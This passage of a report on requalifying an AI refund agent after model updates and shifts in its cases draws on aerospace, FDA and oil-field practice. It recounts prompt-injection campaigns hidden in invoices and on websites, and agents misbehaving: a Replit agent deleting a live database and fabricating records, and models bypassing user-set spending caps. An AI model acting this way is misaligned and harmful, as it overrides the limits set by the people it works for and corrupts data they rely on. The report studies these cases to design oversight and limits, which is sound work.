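Any duty manager should be able to return the agent to limited use without a meeting, but only the auditor can restore its broader autonomy. The retailer can test the return to limited use for one morning every three months. If claims pile up faster than the clerks can settle them, the retailer needs to have more clerks on call or give the agent fewer claims.

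## Requalifying after a change to the model, its tools or its task

Suppose the refund agent has been in broad use for a month when its supplier releases a cheaper model that scores higher on benchmarks. Everything the retailer knows about its agent's error rate comes from the old model. Evidence is gathered on a configuration, meaning a specific combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and data sources. Replacing any of these creates a new configuration with no record of its own. But starting from nothing after every change would waste evidence that is still relevant, so the retailer has to work out how much of it still applies.

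### Reused designs in space engineering

Space engineers face the same question when they put an existing component on a new spacecraft. ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), a handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, treats a readiness level as valid only for a given item, at a given time, in a defined environment. An item at level 9 in one application can fall to level 4 in another. The handbook sorts reused items into four categories:

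| Category | Reused item | New qualification work | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unchanged, from the same maker and process, after tests at least as severe as the new project requires | None | Stays the same |
| B | Unchanged, but after less severe or different tests | Additional tests, decided case by case | 6 |
| C | Changed design, parts, materials, tools, process or supplier | Additional tests or a full programme | None until a new assessment, which can give 4 to 6 |
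| D | Newly designed | Full programme | Needs an assessment |

A category C item ends up below level 6 if the change affects the technology behind its critical function. These levels are from the International Organization for Standardization's scale, whose level 6 matches level 5 on Mankins's scale. Category B therefore agrees with NASA's rule that a proven system drops to level 5 in a different environment.

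For software, ECSS distinguishes between adapting a product through its settings and changing its source code. A product loses its level when its code changes, and reassessment will probably put it at level 4 or 5. This distinction doesn't work for AI agents, because the retailer can rewrite its agent's instructions without changing any code, and the new wording may alter more decisions than a code change would.

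### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

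The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that held a smaller range of numbers. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert, and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran the same software and failed at almost the same moment. The nozzles then swung to their extreme position, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), and the rocket turned abruptly and destroyed itself.

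The calculation had no purpose by then. It was part of a function that aligns the system before launch. On earlier Arianes, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that engineers had kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

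Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, believing that physical limits or large margins made the other three safe. They had no evidence for this from Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Tests of the unit covered harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would meet, but never its trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used other software in place of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Furniss reported in Flight International that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million.

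In the handbook's terms, the project treated a category B item as category A. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that no software function run in flight unless the flight needs it. Agents also accumulate leftovers from earlier versions. If the old model often overlooked the return deadline, the retailer's developers may have added a stern reminder about it. A new model that follows instructions more literally might then send every claim near the deadline to a clerk.

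### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices can have some changes approved before they make them. AI software improves through retraining, and a new application to the FDA for each version would slow this down. A maker can therefore include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissues a 2024 document of the same name. A plan has three parts:

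- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will apply to every device or only some. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, and then of all the changes together.

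The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity staying within a set margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | More phones and tablets whose cameras meet a set specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
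| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

Approved changes have to stay within the device's intended use. The maker also has to carry out each listed change the way it promised, as the ventilator example shows. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker who departs from its plan may be selling a device that is legally adulterated or misbranded.

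The FDA expects makers to compare each modified version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. Suppose the retailer allows each new version of its agent an error rate up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous one. Five updates could then raise the rate from 0.3% to 0.8%, well above the target, even though each one passed. If a version misses its criteria, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out, unless it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

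A device maker that retrains its own model can describe what it is changing, but the retailer usually can't. Its supplier delivers a finished model and may reveal little about how it differs from the last one. The retailer's plan therefore has to rely more on testing, and the tests have to cover everything the model does.

### What each change puts in doubt

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that probably still holds |
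|---|---|---|
| Model version | Error rates, resistance to fraud, behaviour under test, and the ranking of failure modes | Tests of caps and payment checks that work without the model's cooperation |
| Instructions | Decisions that the new wording might affect, and resistance to fraud | The same tests of caps and payment checks |
| Tools, such as a new payment service | Double payments, false reports, and the caps themselves if the tool enforces them | Judgement of claims, if the tool returns the same information in the same form |
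| Memory | Privacy, and the assumption that each case is independent | Tests of the order lookup's own access limits |
| Permissions, such as a higher cap | Size of losses, and how hard fraudsters will try | The error rate on claims the agent already handled |
| Data sources, such as another shop's orders | Whether the agent finds and reads the right order | The error rate on orders from the old source |

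A new model version puts more evidence in doubt than a change to the tools or task. Even if its average score is higher, it can fail at things the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions of small open models the same questions, then counted those that only the old version got right. One new version named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor had correctly chosen the blue whale. In each of the five main updates they studied, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose fewer correct answers.

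Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, that could be used to identify risky questions and send them back to the old model. No single sign worked best for every task and update. All the signs require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial services generally don't provide.

Commercial models change in less predictable ways too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of the same prompts on several versions of Claude. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A person would notice and work around these changes, but a payment service might reject the refund order.

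Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Suppliers can point a general model name at a newer version, and users can guard against this by choosing a name that includes a date.

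Even using a dated version of a model may not ensure that its behavior stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate an agent that adapts to feedback. The measured influence of the evaluations averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same experiment in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. That is plausible, but this is a single case and only the supplier could confirm the cause.

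### Reducing and restoring authority

An owner can link an agent's permissions to the evidence behind them, so that the permissions shrink when the evidence no longer supports them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a way to do this. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, X*ₜ*)

where X*ₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence stops being valid when, for example, it expires. It stops being applicable when the conditions it assumed no longer hold. A test of the old model is still a valid record of that model, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

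Evidence that passes both tests supports claims about the agent, and the owner uses a policy to grant permissions based on those claims, up to a ceiling the owner has set. Suppose the retailer's ceiling is $500 a refund, and its policy requires specialists to have attacked the agent within the past 90 days. On day 91, the claim that the agent resists known frauds is no longer supported, and the cap falls to $50. Once the auditor accepts the results of a new round of attacks, the cap can return to $500. Going above $500 would take a separate decision to raise the ceiling.

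A reduction in the agent's authority also has to apply to actions that have been authorised but not yet carried out. For example, the agent might order a $300 refund at 9:55, and its cap might fall to $50 at 10:00 while the payment is still queued. In the proposed scheme, a counter goes up whenever the agent's authority changes, and each action carries the counter's value from when it was authorised. The payment service rejects any action with an outdated value, so the $300 refund needs a new authorisation.

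The agent keeps its authority after a change that affects none of the relevant evidence or rules, which spares the owner a lot of unnecessary retesting. But this relies on the owner having recorded which evidence depends on which conditions. Ariane's engineers hadn't recorded that their software depended on the trajectory, so a scheme like this would have missed that dependency too. The paper tests the scheme only in a prototype for trading agents, with a simulated broker.

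*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a blunter rule, under which the owner responds to a supplier's release of a new model version by suspending the affected agent until it passes validation again. Agents in the first two risk tiers get no waivers. Suspension makes sense if the new version replaces the old one immediately. If the old version is still available, the refund agent could keep using it, and suspending the agent would needlessly give clerks more than 400 hours of extra work a day.

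### Ten years of testing and two months between models

Åsgard's compressors took about ten years to qualify, while some AI suppliers released models roughly two months apart in 2026. At that rate, a supplier would release about 60 models during one Åsgard programme. The subsea industry also considers its own process slow. *DNV GL Calls for Technology Qualification Standards* (Marine Technology News, 2016) reports a proposal for common methods that would let companies use each other's results and requalify equipment efficiently for slightly different conditions.

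The refund agent's promotion takes at least 90 days: 39 in limited use, 12 at the first wider step and 39 on larger refunds. If the retailer adopted a new model every two months and restarted qualification each time, the agent would never reach broad use.

The retailer could keep the old model. This preserves all the evidence about it and lets the retailer skip releases that offer little. But suppliers eventually retire old models, and the GPT-4o case suggests that a model may change even under a dated name. The retailer has full control only if it runs the model on its own computers, which generally limits it to models whose developers publish the weights.

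A retailer that freezes a model version on a supplier's service should keep checking it, for example by running the same 500 claims every morning. Some answers will differ by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. At 2.8%, about 14 of the 500 answers would differ on a normal day. An unannounced update that changed another 1% would add only five, which the retailer could easily miss, but one that changed 5% would add 25 and stand out.

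Automated regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, make updates cheaper to assess. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set that differs from it. It measures the change between versions as

D = Pr[g*ₜ*(x) ≠ g*ₜ₊₁*(x)]

where g*ₜ*(x) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request x, such as paying or calling a clerk. D shows how many decisions changed, but not whether they improved. It also misses a refund that rises from $40 to $400, since both versions chose to pay. The retailer therefore has to check amounts separately. It should also keep some test claims away from its developers, who might otherwise tune the agent to those claims.

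Running both versions side by side gives much more information. The old model settles real claims while the new one records what it would have done, and clerks judge only the claims on which they differ, without knowing which answer is whose. If the models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so

new error rate = old error rate + *b* − *c*

where *b* is the share of claims that only the new model gets wrong and *c* is the share that only the old one does.

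Suppose the old and new models differ on 400 of 20,000 claims. Only the new model is wrong on 20 of these, and only the old one on 40. On the rest, both answers are acceptable, for example when one model paid a valid claim and the other passed it to a clerk. The new model makes 20 fewer errors in 20,000 claims, so if the old error rate was 0.3%, the new one is about 0.2%. Judging the 400 claims at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, compared with 667 hours for all 20,000.

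Even when the average improves, the error rate can rise for one type of claim. If 15 of the 20 new errors are among 4,000 claims for electronics, and the new model repeats all the old errors there, the error rate for electronics rises from 0.3% to almost 0.7%. The retailer could keep the old model for electronics and use the new one for everything else.

Some evidence about serious failures can carry over as well. The retailer earlier combined 3,000 refunds in which the agent ordered no fraudulent payment with 300 staged frauds that the payment checks blocked. A new model invalidates the first result but not the second, because the payment checks haven't changed. The retailer handles 1,000 refunds a day, so it can collect a new sample of 3,000 in three days. It should still add any frauds that get past the new model to the staged set.

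### Replacing the refund agent's model

The model performs the agent's critical function, judging claims. Replacing it therefore corresponds to a category C change that affects that function, so the new model has to start in the sandbox. The old model can stay in broad use in the meantime. The retailer's auditor could approve the following plan before the supplier releases anything.

The plan covers a newer version of the current model from the same supplier, with the same instructions, tools, permissions and data. The auditor has to make a new decision about an additional tool, a higher cap, longer disputes or a different way of judging errors.

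| Stage for the new model | What happens | Criteria for moving on | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sandbox | It takes all the earlier sandbox tests, plus a test for every failure recorded since | It meets all the original criteria | 7 |
| 2. Shadow | It records its decisions on 20,000 real claims while the old model settles them | Error rate of at most 0.5% in each main product group, and at most 0.1 percentage points above the original version's | 4 |
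| 3. Approval queue | It handles 200 claims a day, and a clerk approves each refund | At most three wrong refunds in 1,550 | 8 |
| 4. Partial use | It pays 1,000 refunds a day itself, and the old model handles the rest | No fraudulent payment ordered in the first 3,000 refunds; no serious failure in 12,000; no unexplained anomaly | 12 |
| 5. Broad use | It takes over all 5,000 refunds a day | The usual rules for demotion apply | |

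The first four stages take 31 days instead of 90. Most of the saving comes from the shadow run, which provides about 4,000 claims for each of five product groups in four days. The approval queue is still necessary because a shadow run doesn't test the new model's own conversations with customers.

The impact assessment would list what the retailer gains, such as lower costs or fewer errors, and what could get worse. It should also consider combined changes. If the developers want to rewrite the instructions for the new model, they should do so before the first stage, so that the tests cover the model and instructions that will be used together. A later rewording would go through the sandbox and a shadow run again. The agent could then go straight back to its previous stage if clerks found no new kind of error and the two versions' outputs differed no more often than the current version's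 outputs differ between runs on the same input.

The retailer should keep the old model ready for at least 30 days after the switch and rehearse switching back. This may not be possible if the supplier is about to retire the old model. With less than 31 days' notice, the new model wouldn't finish the plan in time, and clerks would have to take over most of the claims. The retailer should negotiate a longer notice period before it lays off any clerks.

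## Why an AI agent's environment does not stay as qualified

Even if an AI agent stays the same, it can fail more often when the cases it handles change. The retailer measured its refund agent's error rate on the claims customers sent during the trial. That rate is an average over those claims, so it predicts later errors only while the mix of claims stays the same.

### How far the rate can move

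Sort the cases into types. Let P(x) be the share of type x during qualification, Q(x) its share in later use, and f(x) the agent's chance of failing on it. Then

old rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

new rate = Σ Q(x) f(x)

Let d be the share of cases that have shifted, which is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all the types that became more common. The worst possible shift replaces cases that the agent always gets right with cases that it always gets wrong, so

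new rate ≤ old rate + d

If the trial supports a bound of 0.5% on wrong refunds and 2% of claims then shift, the bound rises to 2.5%, because the agent could get every shifted claim wrong. At that rate it would pay 125 wrong refunds a day instead of 25. The actual rise will usually be smaller. For example, an agent that gets 10% of the shifted claims wrong would have an overall error rate of about 0.7%.

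A much smaller change in the claims can push serious failures above their target of 1 in 100,000. If 1 claim in 10,000 becomes a fraud that always works, the rate can reach 11 in 100,000. At 5,000 refunds a day, one such fraud would go through every two days on average. Clerks who check a random 250 refunds a day would come across one about every 40 days.

The retailer can't fully measure d either. A real photograph of a torn sheet and a good fake belong to different types, because only the real one justifies paying, but they may look the same in every record the retailer keeps. Comparing this month's messages with those from the trial can therefore prove that the mix has shifted, but can't rule out a shift.

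Published failure rates depend on the mix in the same way. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, so 0.05% would be the wrong figure for a refund agent that reads attachments.

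Zhu and Cai write that peer-reviewed benchmarks typically fail to account for changes in the mix of cases, live permissions and changing interfaces. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviour such as strategic deception. They rated none as having high external validity, which would mean there were good grounds to expect the same results in real deployment. The retailer should at least attach a date and a description of the claims to its 0.5% figure, so that people can later judge whether it still applies.

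### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters can push the failure rate towards the bound, because they look for cases the agent gets wrong. Suppose 1 trick in 200 works on the refund agent, and fraudsters try ten new tricks a day. They will find one that works after about 20 days on average, and then have no reason to send anything else. The agent's failure rate against fraud rises from 0.5% to nearly 100%, although nobody has changed the agent.

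Refund fraud already shows how quickly an old assumption can fail. Many shops refund customers without asking for the item back when shipping and inspecting it would cost more than it is worth. Practical Ecommerce points out that this works only if the customer's photo or description depicts the actual product, an assumption that image generators break. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes how Scott Tannen, who runs the home goods company Boll & Branch, became suspicious of a photo of torn sheets. The tear didn't look the way cotton frays, and one image carried an AI watermark. A review of recent claims found a handful of similar images.

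Reports differ on how common this fraud is. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, reports that returns abuse rose 15% in six months and says it stopped an $800,000 fraud ring, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising*. The ring bought cheap items, sent AI-altered photos of damage and collected instant refunds. The retailer Bogg told Digiday it sees such cases only a couple of times a month. Digiday also describes fake shipping receipts and police reports, so asking for more documents won't necessarily stop the fraud.

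*AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man who made AI images of rotten durians and other expensive fruit and used them to get more than 100 refunds, worth over 16,000 yuan in total. He resold the fruit, and a court in Hunan convicted him of fraud. His refunds averaged a little over $20 each, so the refund agent's $50 cap would not have stopped a typical one. The report also describes a clothing seller who listed everything that looked wrong with a buyer's photo. The buyer dropped the claim, but filed it again the next day and asked the shopping platform to step in, and the platform paid.

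Fraudsters can also target the agent itself through prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. Fraudsters sent financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000, with the false names and urgent discounts typical of this scam. They adapted the scam to AI agents by adding instructions that a person couldn't see but an email-reading agent could.

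*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents through indirect prompt injection. India's cybersecurity agency has warned of a related danger, AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business workflows to trigger payments (*AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, The Hacker News, 2026).

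There is also evidence that much of what agents meet today is harmless. Google searched saved copies of public web pages for known injection patterns, and many of the early matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the real injections included pranks, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and attempts to keep agents away, as well as some malicious attacks. But the search left out social media and covered only known patterns, so it would have missed new kinds of injection. A low rate today is also weak evidence about next year, when more agents will be able to pay out money. Google's own security team shares this view. Prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", writes Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

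### Users who bring new tasks

Honest users also change the mix of requests an agent receives. Once it has handled one kind of request well, people ask it for something slightly different, and an agent that accepts free text will usually try to help. Each request looks harmless, so the agent's task widens without anyone deciding that it should.

Anthropic and Andon Labs saw an agent's environment change in 2025, when they let an agent built on Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office that was meant to sell things like snacks and drinks. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent started stocking metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. This was an experiment with playful customers, but the agent ended up in a business it wasn't suited to without anyone attacking it.

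The refund agent could drift without breaking any written rule. Its envelope allows it to settle "refund claims", and during the trial nearly all of these concerned returned, faulty or missing items. Customers might then start asking for the price difference when something they bought goes on sale. That is arguably a refund claim, but the customer is keeping a product that works, and the right decision depends on past prices, which the agent may never have needed before. If such requests grow to 100 a day, d is 2%. An agent that wrongly pays half of them would have an overall error rate of about 1.5%, three times the target.

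### Other agents that react

Customers may soon have their own agents to make these requests. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, noticing that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Few people keep checking the price of a television they already own, but a dot can do it every day. The retailer could therefore receive many more valid price-match claims, which were rare in its trial, and at $300 each they fall within the broad-use cap.

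An update to a popular personal agent could also change how thousands of customers word their claims on the same day, whereas people pick up new habits at different times. Those claims would no longer be independent tests of the shop's agent, just as complaints about one faulty batch of kettles are not independent of each other. Long exchanges between two agents are another risk. Zhu and Cai cite research in which agents debating a problem drifted away from it as the discussion went on. A human customer would probably have given up or called the shop.

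Websites have also started to treat agents differently from people. Alibaba Cloud used prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from visiting AI agents, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). An agent's owner might reasonably have listed a large cloud provider as a trusted site, and the agent would still have encountered the prompts.

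The retailer can prepare for some of this by using other companies' agents as customers in the sandbox, but it can't test how those agents will behave after their next update.

### The agent's own records

An agent that writes to the records it later reads changes its own environment. Suppose a customer claims that a kettle is faulty, and the refund agent notes "kettle faulty" in the order record. When the customer writes again, the agent reads the note as fact and issues a refund, whereas a clerk might remember that nobody inspected the kettle.

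Let e be the rate at which the agent writes wrong notes for reasons unrelated to earlier notes, and let b be the average number of further wrong notes that each one causes. If b is below 1, the total settles at

e / (1 − b)

With e at 0.5%, the total is 1% when b is 0.5 and 5% when b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, errors keep accumulating until someone cleans up the records. A short trial will miss most of this increase, because the agent starts with records that clerks wrote.

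The Replit incident of July 2025 is evidence that agents can corrupt their own working material. Besides deleting the live database, the agent had created a database of some 4,000 people who didn't exist, according to Lemkin. Any test that relied on those people would have measured nothing real. The incident doesn't show how fast later errors grow.

The same problem arises when a coding agent writes both a program and its tests. A misunderstanding can end up in both, and the next task then starts from a faulty program that passes its tests. Some agents also revise their own instructions, skills and memory during use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after such a change just because its name and credentials stay the same. In practice, the owner has to treat the agent's edits to itself like edits by a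 developer.

The retailer's tests can also become less reliable. It builds sandbox cases from settled claims, and after a year of broad use the agent will have settled most of them. If the retailer uses those decisions as the correct answers, the agent will pass by matching its own earlier decisions. Clerks should therefore settle some claims every week without seeing the agent's decisions, and the retailer should draw its correct answers only from those claims.

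### Dots and open-ended settings

OpenAI's dots are exposed to all of these changes at once. Each dot has its own cloud computer, runs around the clock, learns from feedback and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that their tasks range from travel and budgeting to debugging computer systems. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) adds that they can fill in saved logins with permission and will soon have their own email addresses.

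Strangers can reach an agent through its email address and through the web pages it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web pages as untrusted input because site owners, contributors and attackers can all embed instructions in them.

The retailer can describe the mix of claims behind its 0.5%, but a dot has no comparable mix of tasks, because every user gives it different work and every new app changes that work. An average over 600 tasks sampled from all users might fit hardly any individual user, so a single failure rate for "a dot" means little, however carefully someone measures it.

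Claims about controls are easier to support. In the United States, dots can check out for their users, but Keverenge reports that the user still approves every purchase. If a payment system enforces that rule, engineers can test it without knowing what the dot will be asked to buy. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists as controls rules that users write, a protected workspace and a separate check before a dot acts.

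These controls also have gaps. Users may stop reading approval requests, as the retailer's clerks might. A purchase rule does not stop a dot from giving away private information in an email. A separate check that relies on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the dot.

### What compressors, stents and spacecraft meet

The environment also changes in the older industries. Doctors, for example, often use devices outside their approved purpose. The FDA estimated that at least 60% of the drug-coated coronary stents used in the United States in 2006 were placed in patients or blood vessels that the approval didn't cover. The agency's advisers concluded that such use carried higher risks than approved use, though this may be partly because those patients were sicker. With d at 60%, the bound on the failure rate is useless, and estimating that rate requires data from the new patients.

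Producing oil from a reservoir changes it. At Ekofisk, a Norwegian field that began production in 1971, the chalk compacted as oil and gas left it. In 1984 the operator discovered that the seabed had sunk by about three metres, and in 1987 it jacked up its platforms by six metres to keep them clear of the waves. An agent that works from its own records similarly changes the environment it works in.

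Spacecraft meet conditions that nobody foresaw. NASA's InSight lander carried a German-built probe that was supposed to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground on Mars. The probe needed friction from loose soil closing around it, but the soil clumped. The team tried for almost two years and gave up in January 2021 with the probe barely below the surface.

Physical equipment therefore also faces untested uses, side effects and surprises, and the agent's differ only in degree. The difference still matters, because the seabed at Ekofisk sank over many years, while the claims a refund agent handles can change overnight. Physics also limits the conditions a compressor can face, so engineers can calculate the range of reservoir pressures, but nothing comparable limits what customers can write to an agent.

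Fraudsters differ in kind from the physical hazards at Ekofisk because they adapt deliberately. They change their methods when a retailer adds a check, whereas raising a platform doesn't make the chalk beneath it compact faster. Raising the refund agent's cap from $50 to $500 also attracts fraudsters, because a working trick becomes worth ten times as much. The evidence that supported the higher cap therefore becomes less reliable once the cap is raised. Two quiet years at Ekofisk would have suggested slow change, but for the refund agent they could just mean that no serious fraudster had noticed it.

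Clerks face the same fraudsters, yet no retailer requalifies its clerks every month. An agent may need more frequent checks for two reasons. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, while copies of the agent share the same faults. People also notice when something is odd, as Tannen did with the sheets. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* warns that organisations can't assume an agent will recognise exceptional circumstances and hold back as a trusted employee would. Neither reason justifies demanding perfection from the agent. If the same fake photos fool most clerks, the retailer has a problem with photos whether a clerk or an agent reviews them.

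### Keeping the environment narrow

The most direct remedy is to stop unfamiliar cases from reaching the agent. The retailer can make customers choose a type of claim from a list, then send returned, faulty or missing items to the agent, price adjustments to a simple program that compares two prices, and everything else to a clerk. It can also limit the agent to photos taken in the retailer's app and stop it from opening links.

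Every such restriction lowers d, but it also makes the agent less useful for its purpose, which was to handle claims that fixed rules can't settle. The restrictions don't control what people submit through the inputs that remain. A customer can choose "faulty item" and then describe a price adjustment, and a fraudster can use the app to photograph a fake image on a screen.

### Noticing that cases have changed

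Software can compare each claim with those from the trial and send unfamiliar ones to a clerk. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily claims are of a new kind. If the software flags 80 of them, along with 1% of the familiar claims, clerks settle 129 claims, which takes almost 11 hours at five minutes each. The agent still handles the 20 new claims the software missed, which are about 0.4% of its work, so the bound on its error rate is about 0.9% instead of 2.5%.

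This works for drift caused by honest customers, who have no reason to hide a new kind of request. Fraudsters try to look like ordinary customers, so the software may flag very few of their claims. The retailer should therefore rely on the software to catch new tasks, but not to catch fraud until specialists have tried to get past it.

Random sampling can catch wrong refunds even when the claims look ordinary, provided that the clerk can find out the truth. Under the retailer's rules, clerks check 250 random refunds a day, and the agent goes back to limited use if 12 in a sample of 1,000 are wrong. The table shows the average time before the agent goes back to limited use if clerks catch every error in the sample.

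| Error rate after the shift | Chance that one sample triggers demotion | Average time until demotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 5% | 75 days |
| 1% | 30% | 13 days |
| 1.5% | 82% | 5 days |
| 2.5% | More than 99% | 4 days |

Sampling reveals large shifts sooner than small ones, and it is almost useless for catching rare, expensive failures. A clerk who looks at the same fake photo as the agent may also approve it, so for part of the sample the retailer should ask customers to send the item back, even when the postage costs more than the item is worth.

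### Authority that shrinks when conditions change

The retailer's agent already loses its higher cap if nobody has attacked it in the past 90 days. An owner can also tie authority to the state of the environment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested under assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions even though the agent has not changed. The owner can then lower the agent's position limits, require a person's approval or restrict it to recommendations.

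For the refund agent, the triggers might include a product recall, a week in which claims double, or a video that explains how to trick the agent. After any of these, the affected claims could go back to the approval queue until clerks have checked enough of them.

The retailer has to anticipate the trigger and be able to observe it. The same paper acknowledges that writing a requirement into such a scheme guarantees nothing if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. Expiry dates have a different weakness because they follow the calendar. A 90-day limit keeps evidence from getting very old, but a trick that works can spread in an afternoon.

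### Limits that hold whatever the inputs

Of the remedies here, only limits on damage work without predicting the mix of cases. If the payment service stops at $400,000 a day, the agent can't pay out more, whether customers, fraudsters or other agents wrote the messages. The agent must not be able to change or bypass these limits. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies in order to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

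Each limit protects only against what it was designed for, so the retailer needs several. The agent pays out $300,000 on a normal day, so a fraudster could take another $100,000 before the daily stop takes effect. The alarm that suspends payments after ten similar claims would cut that to $5,000, unless the fraudster makes the claims look different. The man with the durians would have triggered neither, since his refunds were small and he could have spread them over months.

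Limits per customer would counter his method better. If each account can receive only three automatic refunds in 90 days, getting 100 refunds in that time takes 34 accounts. A lawyer quoted by 肖 points out that new accounts are easy to open, so the retailer would also have to treat those more strictly. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor in the same report, suggests letting software make the first decision on ordinary small claims, while people review large orders, frequent refunds and claims from newly registered accounts.

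These rules inconvenience some honest customers, such as those who are new or have had three faulty deliveries in a row. The retailer can estimate in advance how often this will happen by running each rule on last year's claims and counting the valid ones that would have gone to a clerk.
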